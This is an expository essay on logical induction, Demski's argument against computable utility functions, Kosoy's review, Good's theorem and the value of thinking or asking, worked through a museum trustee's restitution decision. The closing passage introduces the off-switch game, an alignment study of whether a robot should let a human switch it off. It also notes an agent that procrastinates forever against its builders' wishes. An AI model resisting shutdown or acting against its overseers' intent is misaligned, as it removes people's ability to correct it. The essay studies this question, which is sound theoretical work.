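Some questions show no pattern to a reasoner with limited time. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of digits of π too far out for any known shortcut to reach. Their theorem for such cases requires that a program can efficiently write down the sequence of sentences, that the axioms prove or refute each sentence, and that the sequence is pseudorandom with some frequency p. This last condition means that a proportion p of the sentences are true in the long run, and that no efficient method of selecting sentences from the sequence finds a different proportion.

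More exactly, a way of picking gives each sentence a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. The weights may depend on the inductor's own prices, but only continuously. If the weighted proportion of truths tends to p for all such weightings, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches p. So if the remote digits of π are hard to predict, the day-n price of the nth sentence "this digit is a 7" will approach 10 cents as n grows. Later computation will then take each sentence's price to $1 or $0.

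This partly justifies treating the trustee's unfinished tests as coin tosses. Suppose that in a long series of restitution cases, each with its own tests, half of the tests favour the family with no efficiently detectable pattern. An inductor's prices for those tests will approach 0.5. Justifying her credence of 5/16 after one unfavourable test requires a further assumption. A program must be able to quickly list the cases whose first test went against the family, and in 5/16 of those cases, again with no efficiently detectable pattern, at least three of the other four tests must favour the family. Independence between the tests is one way for this to be true, but the theorem doesn't establish that the tests are independent.

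A related theorem concerns calibration. Suppose the axioms decide every sentence in a sequence, and on infinitely many days n, an inductor's price for the nth sentence falls between, say, 0.79 and 0.81. (The precise version counts days near the edges of the range as fractions.) If the proportion of true sentences among those priced in the range converges, its limit lies within that range. If the proportion doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to the range infinitely often.

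The exception matters because the answers to many questions can depend on a single fact. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on, where every sentence in a cluster is true if a particular remote digit of π is even, and false otherwise. A reasoner who can't predict the digit should give each sentence a credence of 0.5. If a cluster of a billion sentences turns out true, her record will look badly calibrated, although she did nothing wrong. A stronger version of the pseudorandomness theorem shows that the inductor's prices still approach 0.5 in this case. An agent's values may well have this structure, since a single unresolved principle can decide thousands of cases the same way.

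The last result, non-dogmatism, applies to sentences that the prover never settles. If the axioms don't prove φ, its limiting price is below 1, and if they don't refute φ, its limiting price is above 0. Suppose the price of an unrefuted sentence sank towards zero. A trader with $1 could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on. It would never spend more than its dollar, but it would keep adding shares, each worth $1 under some labelling still open. This result matters for an agent's values only where the axioms leave a value undecided.

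The non-dogmatism theorem also means that an inductor never becomes certain of a general rule just from seeing it hold in case after case. The logician Haim Gaifman wanted good reasoners to become certain of such a rule, at least once they had seen every case. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit.

If the trustee's axioms don't describe the contents of the archive letter, she can condition on a sentence ψ that does. Her new price for any sentence φ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1. These new prices form a logical inductor for her axioms with ψ added, so all the theorems above still apply. An agent can therefore use a single set of prices for both empirical and logical uncertainty.

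### Logically uncertain variables

The value of an outcome is usually a number, unlike the answer to the yes-or-no question of whether the family's claim is rightful. To handle numbers, Garrabrant and colleagues define a logically uncertain variable, or LUV, as a formula with one blank for a number, where the axioms prove that exactly one number fits. "The number whose square is 9 and which is greater than 0" picks out 3. "1 if there are infinitely many twin primes, and 0 otherwise" also picks out one number, but nobody knows which. The output of a known program on input 7 is also a LUV if the program is certain to finish, and one can write the formula without running the program.

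A LUV is like a random variable in ordinary probability theory, which takes different values in different possible worlds. But the axioms fix a LUV's definition, and often its value, so the agent's uncertainty about it may be purely logical. The definitions below are for LUVs between 0 and 1, the same range as the utilities used so far.

The obvious way to estimate a LUV X from prices is to divide the range into intervals, multiply the lower end of each by the price of "X lies in this interval" and add up the results. But the prices may not yet reflect the fact that X has only one value. If "X is above 0.5 and at most 0.75" and "X is above 0.75" both cost 90 cents, the estimate is at least 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1.125, which is more than X can be. Garrabrant and colleagues use thresholds instead:

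Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × Σᵢ Pₙ(X > i/n), where i runs from 0 to n − 1

This is an average of n prices, so it always lies between 0 and 1. The letter n stands for both the day and the number of thresholds. The authors call this choice arbitrary, but it makes the estimate finer as time passes.

Let X be the value, by an agent's own standard, of an outcome it hasn't finished evaluating. The prices in this table are invented. Day 4 has four thresholds. The definition requires more on the later day, but the table keeps the same four so that any change in the average comes from the prices alone.

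| Sentence | Price on day 4 | Price on a later day |
|---|---|---|
| X > 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| X > 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| X > 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| X > 0.75 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average of the four | 0.55 | 0.45 |

On day 4 the prices add up to 2.2, so the agent estimates X at 0.55. Between the two days the prover shows that X is at most 0.75. The price of the last sentence falls to 0, two of the other prices also fall, and the estimate drops to 0.45 through deduction alone. Given an alternative worth exactly 0.5, the agent would have favoured X on day 4 but would now favour the alternative.

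An agent that simply conditioned its day-4 prices on "X is not above 0.75" would get 0.875, 0.625, 0.25 and 0, which average about 0.44. The table's figures are close to these but not equal. The prover may have released other relevant theorems in the meantime, and the criterion doesn't require an inductor to follow Bayes' theorem from one day to the next. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, admit that their algorithm's way of updating is "not very transparent". The trustee wanted to know how far half an hour's thought should move her credence. Logical induction gives no simple formula for a single change of this kind, though it constrains such changes over the long run.

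Four thresholds also give a coarse estimate. If the agent knew that X was exactly 0.6, the first three sentences would be true and the fourth false, so the formula would round X up to the next quarter and give 0.75. With n thresholds, the rounding error is at most 1/n, so it approaches zero as n grows.

These expectations behave much like ordinary ones in the long run. Eₙ(X) converges for every LUV, and its limit is the average value of X over all the labellings consistent with the axioms, weighted by the limiting prices. For a variable that is 1 if a sentence is true and 0 if it is false, the expectation approaches the sentence's price. If the axioms prove that an outcome's value is 0.7 times its fairness plus 0.3 times its benefit to the public, the agent's estimate of that value approaches the same weighted sum of its estimates of fairness and public benefit. Further theorems cover what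 an inductor expects its own later estimates to be, which bears on whether an agent's values stay stable while it thinks.

### The lack of finite-time guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues say that an inductor learns a pattern "in a timely manner" if, for any margin of error, there is some day after which the price of the nth sentence on day n always stays within that margin. None of these theorems limits how late that day may be, and they describe the convergence bounds for their own algorithm as poor.

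The criterion does not constrain prices over any finite stretch of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed arbitrarily on finitely many days. It could price every sentence at zero on day 23, or give nonsensical prices for the first million days. Traders would profit from this, but only by a finite amount, and the criterion forbids only unlimited profit.

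Two logical inductors with the same axioms and the same theorem prover can disagree by any amount for any finite length of time. Two agents with the same standard and the same facts could therefore value an outcome at 0.9 and 0.2 without either violating the logical induction criterion. If the standard settles the value, their estimates will eventually converge, but the agents may have to act long before that.

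The disagreement arises even if no one tampers with the prices. In the example of the two traders, the price was 0.77 because the trader who favoured 0.9 came first on the list. If the other trader comes first, the price is 0.63. Whoever writes the algorithm can choose either order, and the theorems still hold.

Ordinary Bayesian agents have the same problem, as a defender can fairly point out, since two of them may start with very different credences and take a long time to agree. But a Bayesian's credences always obey the laws of probability, while an inductor's may break them on any given day. The criterion is therefore a good test of a method of reasoning over an unlimited future, but it does little to show whether a particular estimate is reasonable now. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that it captures part of good reasoning about logical facts.

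The theorems on provability and pseudorandomness are about sequences of sentences, but the trustee has to decide about one painting. For any one sentence, the criterion guarantees only that its price will be right in the limit. To use the theorems, she has to treat her question as one of a series, and it belongs to many. It could be the next case about inheritance, a good-faith buyer or a sale under threat, and the proportion of rightful claims might differ between the three. Likewise, a sentence about a program's output on input 32 belongs to one series about that program's outputs and to another about facts concerning input 32. An inductor's price has to suit all of these series in the long run, but the theorems don't determine how it should balance them for one case today.

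The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. Each day it runs a growing list of trading programs and searches by brute force for prices that satisfy all of them at once. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Allowing only faster traders, such as those that run in time proportional to n², would speed up the inductor, but it would then miss patterns that slower traders could have found.

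The algorithm also doesn't prioritize the questions its user needs answered. It assigns probabilities to the sentences that its traders mention, and the prover releases theorems in its own order. In the week before a board meeting, the trustee's inductor could use its computation on the digits of π instead of the question she has to decide.

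## Utility as a logically uncertain variable

A logical inductor can estimate any number that a formula defines, including numbers that no program can compute. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski builds on this to argue that a rational agent doesn't need a function that assigns a utility to each complete world. The agent can instead treat utility as a logically uncertain variable (LUV) and revise its estimate as it observes and thinks.

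### Reductive utility

Demski's target is a view that he calls reductive utility. It has three tenets:

- An agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, or "worlds".
- A utility function assigns each world a number, and these numbers represent the agent's preferences.
- The utility function is computable. Some program takes a description of a world and a margin of error, always stops, and prints the world's utility to within that margin.

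He had heard the view in conversation but had not seen anyone defend it in print, and he admits he may be attacking a straw man.

On this view, the description of a world is a very long list of answers to yes-or-no questions about particles, or whatever else turns out to be physically fundamental. No answer follows from the others, and together they describe the world completely. The utility function has to derive whatever the agent cares about from this list. If the agent values beauty, for example, the function must contain something that detects beauty in an arrangement of particles.

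It follows that an agent can be uncertain about value only because it is uncertain which world it lives in. Once it has the whole list, it has no moral facts left to wonder about. This view can't account for the trustee, who has read every document and still doesn't know whether returning the painting is right.

The three tenets exclude only further facts. An agent with the whole list may still be uncertain about utility because it has not run the program that computes it, and the tenets rule out this uncertainty only if a theorist also assumes logical omniscience. A theorist can therefore allow logical uncertainty about value without giving up reductive utility. Demski's separate argument against reductive utility concerns computability.

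### A preference that no program can compute

A program that stops has read only finitely many of the answers on the list, so it prints the same number for any two worlds that agree on those answers. A computable utility function must therefore be continuous, in the sense that answers far enough down the list can make only a tiny difference to the result.

In Demski's counterexample, an agent has a button. Pressing it on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. A world can be written as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. A program could read the string and print 10 when it reached the 1, but if the string is all zeros, the program never stops.

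No program can avoid this problem. Suppose a program read the first million zeros of the all-zero string, then stopped and correctly printed −10. It would also print −10 for the world in which the agent first presses the button on day 1,000,001, although that world is worth 10.

A defender of reductive utility can welcome this result, because preferences like these lead to paradoxes. The computability requirement rules them out, along with the St Petersburg gamble, whose expected winnings are infinite. Demski replies that anyone who finds the preference legitimate has a reason to drop the requirement instead. The preference doesn't look perverse, since wanting a debt repaid eventually, or a species never to die out, is a preference of the same kind.

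### Desirability without worlds

Demski's alternative starts from the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, a decision theory named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It assigns a probability and a desirability directly to propositions, such as "the museum returns the painting". An agent can combine propositions with "and", "or" and "not", but they need not be sets of worlds. The axioms assume that any proposition, however detailed, can be made more specific, so no proposition fully describes a world.

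One rule connects the desirabilities. Let B₁, B₂ and so on be propositions of which exactly one is true. The desirability V of a proposition A is then

V(A) = Σᵢ P(Bᵢ | A) × V(A and Bᵢ)

Suppose the trustee doesn't yet know whether the painting's present owner bought it in good faith. She gives a probability of 0.4 that he did, whether or not the museum returns the painting. If he did, returning the painting has a desirability of 0.2 for her, and if he didn't, 0.7. The desirability of returning it must then be 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.5. She could split each possibility further, for example by how long he has owned the painting, but she doesn't have to.

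In the standard theory, the utilities of worlds are basic and determine the 0.5. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework treats none of the three desirabilities as more basic than the others, so if the trustee is surer of the 0.5 and the 0.2 than of the 0.7, she can use them to work out the 0.7. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

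Such an agent can handle the button because it needs only a probability that it will ever press, which it can update each day. It never has to evaluate an endless string. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.9 × 2⁻ⁿ that it will press on day n, and 0.1 that it never will. (Demski gives "never" a probability of one half, but the calculation is the same.) The probabilities of pressing add up to 0.9, so the initial desirability of its situation is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.

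After three days without a press, the remaining days have a total probability of 0.9/8 = 0.1125, while "never" still has 0.1. The probability that the agent will press at some point is now 0.1125/0.2125, or about 0.53. The desirability has fallen to 10 × 0.53 − 10 × 0.47, or about 0.6.

| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 6.4 |
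| 2 | 0.69 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.36 | −2.8 |
| 5 | 0.22 | −5.6 |

These figures satisfy the averaging rule. At the start, the agent has a 0.45 chance of pressing on day 1, which is worth 10, and a 0.55 chance of reaching the second row of the table, which is worth about 6.4. The weighted average is 8.

Each update takes a halving, an addition and a division. But the agent's utility would be discontinuous and uncomputable if written as a function of worlds. A world with a press on day n is worth 10, however large n is. As n grows, these worlds agree with the all-zero world for longer, but the all-zero world is worth −10.

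The agent should press at once, since pressing is worth 10 and another idle day would leave it with 6.4. Demski offers this example only to illustrate how an agent can coherently update a discontinuous preference, and doesn't claim that it solves the paradoxes about procrastination. He adds that a more complicated prior could make the updates extremely hard to calculate.

### From coherent expectations to expectations that are hard to exploit

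The Jeffrey–Bolker axioms still require more than a real agent can achieve, because its probabilities and desirabilities must fit together perfectly, and checking that they do may take unlimited reasoning. Demski therefore uses the standard from logical induction, which lets an agent revise its expectations in any way as long as nobody can too easily exploit them with a Dutch book. A logically uncertain variable (LUV) replaces the utility function.

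He gives no formal definition and says there are several ways to set this up. One is to write a formula for the utility. For the button, it could be "1 if the agent ever presses, and 0 otherwise". Multiplying the expectation by 20 and subtracting 10 puts it back on the original scale.

In the comments under his post, Demski describes a looser arrangement in which utility is an undefined symbol. Traders buy and sell shares in it as people trade collectors' items, even though the shares may never pay out. The market only pushes the agent's expectations of utility toward consistency with one another and with its other beliefs. This departs from the idea that reflection works out the implications of a fixed standard, because the arrangement has no such standard.

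What an inductor guarantees about utility depends on how far the axioms determine it.

### A slow program computes the utility

Suppose the trustee's standard is a program that simulates a century of deliberation about an outcome and then prints a number between 0 and 1. The program always finishes, but usually too late to be useful. Reductive utility allows for a standard like this, and logical induction gives its strongest guarantees in this case. Running the program on any outcome gives a proof of its output from the axioms, so the inductor's estimate for each outcome converges to the correct value.

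Garrabrant and colleagues also prove results about the average difference between such estimates and the program's output. If the agent estimates the value of one outcome after another, and the program finishes evaluating each outcome included in the average before the next one comes up, this difference tends to zero, with overestimates and underestimates cancelling out.

This remains true if an efficient rule picks out some of these outcomes, provided it keeps picking them indefinitely. The rule may depend on the agent's own estimates, as long as its selections vary continuously with them. For example, it could select the outcomes the agent rates above 0.8, with partial weight for those near that threshold. An agent that tends to choose what it rates highly therefore won't be disappointed on average in the long run.

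If the evaluations lag too far behind, the guarantee is weaker. The average error repeatedly gets arbitrarily close to zero, but it may grow in between.

### A proof settles the utility, but the agent can't know that it will

Now suppose the agent has to choose a robot that will decide when to press the button, and the agent has the complete code of each candidate. A robot is worth 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. Working out a robot's value is a version of the halting problem, so no program can do it correctly for every robot.

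The axioms may still settle the value of a particular robot. If it presses on day five billion, a record of its run up to that day proves that it does. If it never presses, there may be a short proof that it doesn't, perhaps because the code contains no instruction to press. If either proof exists, the inductor's estimate converges to the right value.

Provability induction also applies to families of robots if an efficient program can write out their code one robot after another. If every robot in the family eventually presses, the agent's estimates for new robots approach 10 before it finds the individual proofs. If, for each robot, the axioms prove that it never presses, the estimates approach −10.

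But the century-long deliberation was certain to finish, so the agent knew that an answer would come. With a robot, the agent may search for a proof for a thousand years without knowing whether the search will ever end, because no general test distinguishes a robot whose proof is very long from one that has no proof.

### No proof settles the utility

Some robots never press the button, although the axioms can't prove that they won't. Since the axioms don't refute "this robot will press", non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price of that sentence above 0. Garrabrant and colleagues give a lower bound on this limiting price, C × 2^(−κ), where κ is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a positive constant. The agent's estimate of the robot's value therefore stays above −10 forever, even though the true value is −10.

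Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-n price of "the robot will press within f(n) steps" approaches 0 for any computable function f, however fast it grows. The agent therefore comes to expect no press within 2ⁿ steps, or within any other period it can calculate, but still thinks there may be one someday. These beliefs are consistent because the axioms allow interpretations that contain "non-standard" numbers, which are larger than every ordinary whole number. In such an interpretation, the robot can press on a non-standard day without violating the axioms.

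The lower bound doesn't determine the price's limit. A small change to the known algorithm can make the price of an unsettled sentence converge to any chosen fraction between 0 and 1. Let s be the sentence "this robot will press", and suppose the chosen limit is 0.8.

The algorithm sets prices against a single merged trader, which can't lose more than $2. If it instead sets prices against this trader and a second one that orders 0.8 − p shares in s every day, where p is that day's price, their combined gain stays below $1, so the second trader's gain stays below $3. Both bounds hold whether s is true or false, because no proof ever rules out either possibility.

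If each share in s is valued at 80 cents, the added trader gains (0.8 − p)² dollars each day, which is never negative. Its total gain is then 0.8 times its gain if s is true plus 0.2 times its gain if s is false, so the total also stays below $3. Because the daily squares always add up to less than 3, they must shrink to zero, so p converges to 0.8.

These prices still form a logical inductor. The added trader can't lose more than $12, because a larger loss would make its gain by the 80-cent measure negative. The merged trader's gain therefore stays below $13, and no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

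Replacing 0.8 with 0.3 gives a second inductor with the same axioms and theorem prover. In the limit, the first agent values the robot at 20 × 0.8 − 10 = 6 and the second values it at 20 × 0.3 − 10 = −4. If the alternative to the robot is worth 0, they will make opposite choices indefinitely. Further computation won't resolve this disagreement, though it would resolve one about a slow program.

Averaging the two agents doesn't provide a neutral answer. The title of *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* indicates that a mixture of two inductors need not be an inductor. According to a comment there, most mixtures of two different limits are not the limit of any inductor, because there are uncountably many mixing proportions but only countably many inductors. The comment leaves open whether every mixture in computable proportions is the limit of an inductor.

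If an agent's utility is represented by a symbol, and no axiom or observation constrains that symbol beyond its range, the choice of inductor alone determines the value the agent's estimate settles on. Demski hopes that human feedback can supply some of the missing information.

### Procrastinating forever

Demski concedes that such an agent could put off pressing the button forever when waiting has a real benefit. This doesn't happen in his simple example, because the slightest doubt that the agent will press the button later is a reason to press it now.

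For example, suppose that pressing is worth 2 today, but 10 once a certain program has finished running, and that never pressing is still worth −10. The program will run forever, but this can't be proved from the axioms. Each day the agent compares pressing now with waiting for the program to finish. If its probability that the program will finish settles at 0.8, waiting is worth about 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so it waits. It repeats this calculation every day, so it never presses and gets −10. An agent whose probability settled at 0.3 would value waiting at −4 and press.

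The agent that waits hasn't made a mistake in its reasoning. Demski calls it "perfectly coherent" to believe that you'll stop procrastinating when you won't. The agent has examined its own decisions as well as it can, but reasoning about what it will eventually do is fallible. Demski still counts this as a problem for AI alignment, because people who had built such a system might strongly object to its behaviour.

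The concession applies only to agents with no deadline. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* discusses a version in which each agent leaves the button to a successor that it trusts to press it, so the button may never be pressed if the chain of successors is endless. In a finite universe, or if the first agent builds in a countdown that every successor has to continue, some agent eventually presses it. A deadline also makes the utility computable, since a program can stop reading the string at the deadline.

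### Kosoy's review

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, reviewed *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* and found the case for the Jeffrey–Bolker framework weak. But she agrees with Demski that reductive utility has a serious problem with concepts. If an agent's utility function takes arrangements of particles as its input, the agent has to rebuild the function when physicists replace particles with something else in their theories. It would be more natural to state the agent's preferences in terms of what it cares about, such as human welfare.

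But Kosoy thinks the framework offers "only some hint of a solution". A full solution would specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions, explain how observations change the desirability of those propositions, and include a proof that an agent built this way behaves well. She thinks Demski expects logical induction to do all this but hasn't shown that it can.

This objection is largely correct. Logical induction provides a formal language, a way to revise probabilities and many theorems, but the theorems are about beliefs, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that theirs is not a decision-making algorithm. Demski doesn't explain how a sentence about human welfare would get its desirability, and he doesn't prove anything about the choices of an agent that used his scheme.

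Kosoy also argues that an agent can solve the problem of concepts while keeping its utility function. Her example is infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which the agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and judges its options by the worst case in the set. She acknowledges that the theory has drawbacks, mainly the monotonicity principle, which roughly prevents the agent from wanting fewer computations to take place. But if the theory works, changes in an agent's picture of physics are not a reason to abandon utility functions.

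Her other main objection concerns computability. The probabilities in the prior of Demski's button agent were easy to add up. Kosoy changes the prior. Suppose someone generates a computer program by tossing a coin for each bit of its code, and the agent presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. A computer can work out the probability of a press on any given day. But the probability that the agent ever presses the button is the probability that a random program ever halts. No program can compute this number, known as Chaitin's constant, to arbitrary precision. The button's desirability, which is 20 times this number minus 10, is therefore also uncomputable. Kosoy asks how often an uncomputable utility function will have computable expectations, as Demski's argument requires.

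A logical inductor would give this agent a number to act on each day, but the numbers would converge to the wrong value. Some programs never halt although the axioms can't prove it, and the inductor gives each of them a positive probability of halting, even in the limit. Its limiting estimate of Chaitin's constant is therefore too high. Kosoy's example shows that replacing worlds with propositions doesn't make updates easy in general, though it doesn't refute Demski's claim that they *can* be easy when utility is uncomputable.

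She also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. Researchers don't yet fully understand rational agents with computable ones, and she would rather study the simpler case first. With discontinuous preferences, there may also be no best policy. If pressing on day n is worth 10 − 1/n and never pressing is worth −10, then whatever day the agent picks, the next day would have been slightly better.

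Demski gave some reasons for the generality in the comments under his post. He wanted to allow every preference a rational agent could have, to avoid ruling out some that humans actually have, though he said he had not yet done anything to validate this approach. Where no best policy exists, he would ask only for a limit on how much the agent loses through its mistakes. He also suggested that people may never finish reconciling different ways of describing what matters, such as those of an economist and a hippie. If so, they may never be able to write down their values as a function of a fixed set of things.

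In reply to a more favourable review by Ben Pace, Demski conceded that he had made reductive utility more extreme than necessary. He had wanted to argue that beliefs can be about propositions instead of worlds, that utility can be too, and that uncomputable utility then seems less strange. He had combined these points into what he called "a false dichotomy for illustration", and he credited most of the ideas to Jeffrey.

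Someone can therefore accept the points about propositions and still require utility to be computable. A computable utility would be enough for the trustee, because the problems with unsettled sentences don't arise if her standard is a program that always finishes.

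## Choosing whether to act, think or ask

An agent that treats utility as a logically uncertain variable can estimate the value of each option at current prices and take the option with the highest estimate. The trustee values the reading scheme at 0.6 and returning the painting at 0.5, so if she has to act now, she should fund the scheme.

She can also think before choosing. To compare this with acting at once, she has to estimate how good her eventual choice would be. If she thinks the question through completely, she will either find that the claim is rightful and return the painting, for a value of 1, or find that it isn't and fund the scheme, for a value of 0.6. She gives each outcome a credence of 0.5, so thinking the question through has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, before subtracting anything for the time and effort it takes. The value of computation is the expected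 gain over acting at once, which here is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

Half an hour may not be enough to finish. Suppose it would move her credence to 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances. At 0.8 she would return the painting and at 0.2 she would fund the scheme, so partial thought is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. If half an hour could move her only to 0.58 or 0.42, it would add nothing, because she would fund the scheme either way.

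An ideal agent never gains anything by thinking, because it is logically omniscient and already knows the result of any computation. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets an exercise in which such an agent can turn left, turn right, or sit down to compute which is better. If computing reduces utility at all, turning left or turning right generally has higher expected utility. Computation has positive value only for an agent with logical uncertainty.

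### Good's theorem

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can't lower an agent's expected utility. Suppose an experiment has possible results e₁, e₂ and so on, and let E(Vⱼ | eₖ) be the expected value of option j after result eₖ. An agent that chooses now gets

maxⱼ Σₖ P(eₖ) × E(Vⱼ | eₖ)

and an agent that looks at the result before choosing gets

Σₖ P(eₖ) × maxⱼ E(Vⱼ | eₖ).

The first agent has to pick one option for all the results, while the second can pick the best option for each. The second could ignore the result and do what the first does, so it can't do worse on average. It does better if some possible result would change its choice.

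Others saw this before Good. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in unpublished notes in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024) points to another forerunner, a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extended the theorem to evidence that makes a claim more probable without making it certain. London and Mohseni have a related theorem about drawing finer distinctions among one's options.

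### When the evidence is a thought

Good's proof concerns experiments, but Skyrms showed that the theorem also covers an agent who is "just going to think". Such an agent can't list in advance the arguments it might come up with, but it can list the credences it might end up with. Skyrms needs only one condition on those credences, which he calls M. The agent's present credence in a claim, given that its later credence in it will be x, must also be x.

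The trustee meets condition M if she thinks the family's claim has an 80% chance of being rightful in the cases where half an hour's thought would take her credence to 0.8, and a 20% chance in the cases where it would take her credence to 0.2. Her present credence then equals the average of her possible later ones: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. With a credence of p, her best option is worth 0.6 or p, whichever is greater. Plotted against p, this value is flat up to 0.6 and then rises. A straight line joining any two points on the graph never passes below it, so thinking, which spreads her credence out around 0.5, can't lower the expected value of her choice.

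Good's proof also assumes that getting the information doesn't change what the options are worth. Skyrms illustrates how this assumption can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and tests it by lighting it. Thinking is usually safer, but *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* mentions a musician who would ruin a performance by calculating the expected utility of each note.

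Condition M is harder for a bounded reasoner to meet. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a remark from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's 1991 book *Do the Right Thing* that estimates made under time limits "cannot obey the standard axioms of probability and utility theory". Suppose half an hour's thought would make the trustee more confident but no more accurate, so that the claim has a 50% chance of being rightful even when her credence ends at 0.8. She would then return the painting half the time, for an average of 0.5, and fund the scheme the other half, for 0.6. Thinking would be worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55, less than acting at once.

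A logical inductor's forecasts of its own later prices are also prices, and they are not guaranteed to be accurate on any particular day. For an agent that relies on these forecasts, Good's theorem supports a policy of thinking before acting over a long series of choices much better than it supports thinking before a single choice, such as this afternoon's decision about the painting.

The theorem can also fail when something predicts what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to also take a transparent box containing $1,000. Under Jeffrey's decision theory, you should take only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that it contains the million. Suppose the predictor offers you a free look inside, and she is just as accurate about people who get this offer.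 Skyrms points out that if you followed Jeffrey's theory, you would refuse. After looking, you would take both boxes whatever you saw, and people who take both boxes usually find the opaque one empty. This matters for Demski's proposal, which values options by Jeffrey's rule.

Skyrms argues that causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes, restores the theorem. Schwarz disagrees in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. In one of his cases, you can check whether it is raining before you choose between two boxes. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected you to check, and $2 in the white box if she didn't. You think the two predictions are equally likely. If you don't check, you take the white box, with an expected payoff of $1. If you check, you become convinced that she expected it, so you take the black box, which has an expected payoff of only 50 cents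 by your present credences. The trustee faces no such predictor, but a computer program whose code other people can read might face one.

### What thinking costs

The value of computation doesn't account for the time and energy that thinking uses, or the opportunities missed meanwhile. In rational metareasoning, the field to which Russell and Wefald's book belongs, a computation is one more action, to be taken only if its expected benefit outweighs these losses. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Devika Subramanian, traces part of the idea to Good, who distinguished perfect "type I" rationality from "type II" rationality, which applies to decisions about how to deliberate. Good discussed one application in chess programs, which can't examine every line of play and so have to select which ones to examine.

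An agent that judges one step at a time can choose badly. Suppose that ten minutes' thought would move the trustee's credence only to 0.58 or 0.42. Ten minutes alone would then be worthless, but several such periods might move her credence to 0.8 or 0.2. If she compared each period separately with acting at once, she would never start thinking.

Skyrms describes the opposite mistake, in which free information is always available and an agent never acts because it always waits for the next piece. Good's theorem compares choosing now with choosing after one experiment, so it doesn't justify postponing a choice forever. Skyrms concludes that an agent has to evaluate its whole strategy for deliberating, including any chance that the strategy never leads to a decision. A time limit with a default choice is one way to rule out that chance.

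Working out whether to think also takes thought, which creates a regress. The trustee, for example, needed some way to arrive at the figures of 0.8 and 0.2 for the next half hour. Russell and his colleagues avoid the regress with bounded optimality, under which an agent does well if it runs the best program available for its hardware. The designer then compares the programs, though finding the best one is generally hard. Logical induction doesn't supply the missing figures either. *ARCHES* notes that it gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task, so an inductor may have a reasonable credence in a claim but no estimate of the computation needed to settle it.

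### Asking someone who knows

Suppose the trustee can consult a lawyer who has already worked through the same principles and knows the answer. His answer would tell her exactly what complete thought would, so asking is worth 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75, where the 0.05 is a deduction for his fee and the delay. The table compares asking with her other options, using two possible deductions for complete thought. The deduction for half an hour's partial thought is half as large in each case.

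| Option | Value before cost | Net value if complete thought costs 0.10 | Net value if complete thought costs 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Think for half an hour | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Think the question through | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Ask the lawyer | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If complete thought costs 0.10, she should ask the lawyer, but if it costs 0.02, she should work out the answer herself. Her values and the lawyer's knowledge are the same in both cases.

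Asking is worth less if the adviser is less reliable. If he gives the right answer with probability r, whichever answer is right, her credence that the claim is rightful becomes r when he says it is. Asking is worth 0.5 × r + 0.5 × 0.6 before the fee, provided r is at least 0.6. At r = 0.9 this is 0.75, or 0.70 after the fee. If r is below 0.6, she would fund the scheme whatever he said, so his advice would be worthless to her.

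### The off-switch game

The same arithmetic explains why a machine might let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, which is worth an unknown amount U to her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait, in which case she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

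Suppose the trustee has a machine that can return the painting, and the money goes to the reading scheme if the machine is off. Relative to funding the scheme, returning the painting has a value U of +0.4 if the claim is rightful and −0.6 if it isn't. With a credence of 0.5 that the claim is rightful, acting at once has an expected value of −0.1. If the machine waits, and the trustee knows the answer and chooses rationally, she will let it continue only when U is +0.4. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which was also the value of complete thought.

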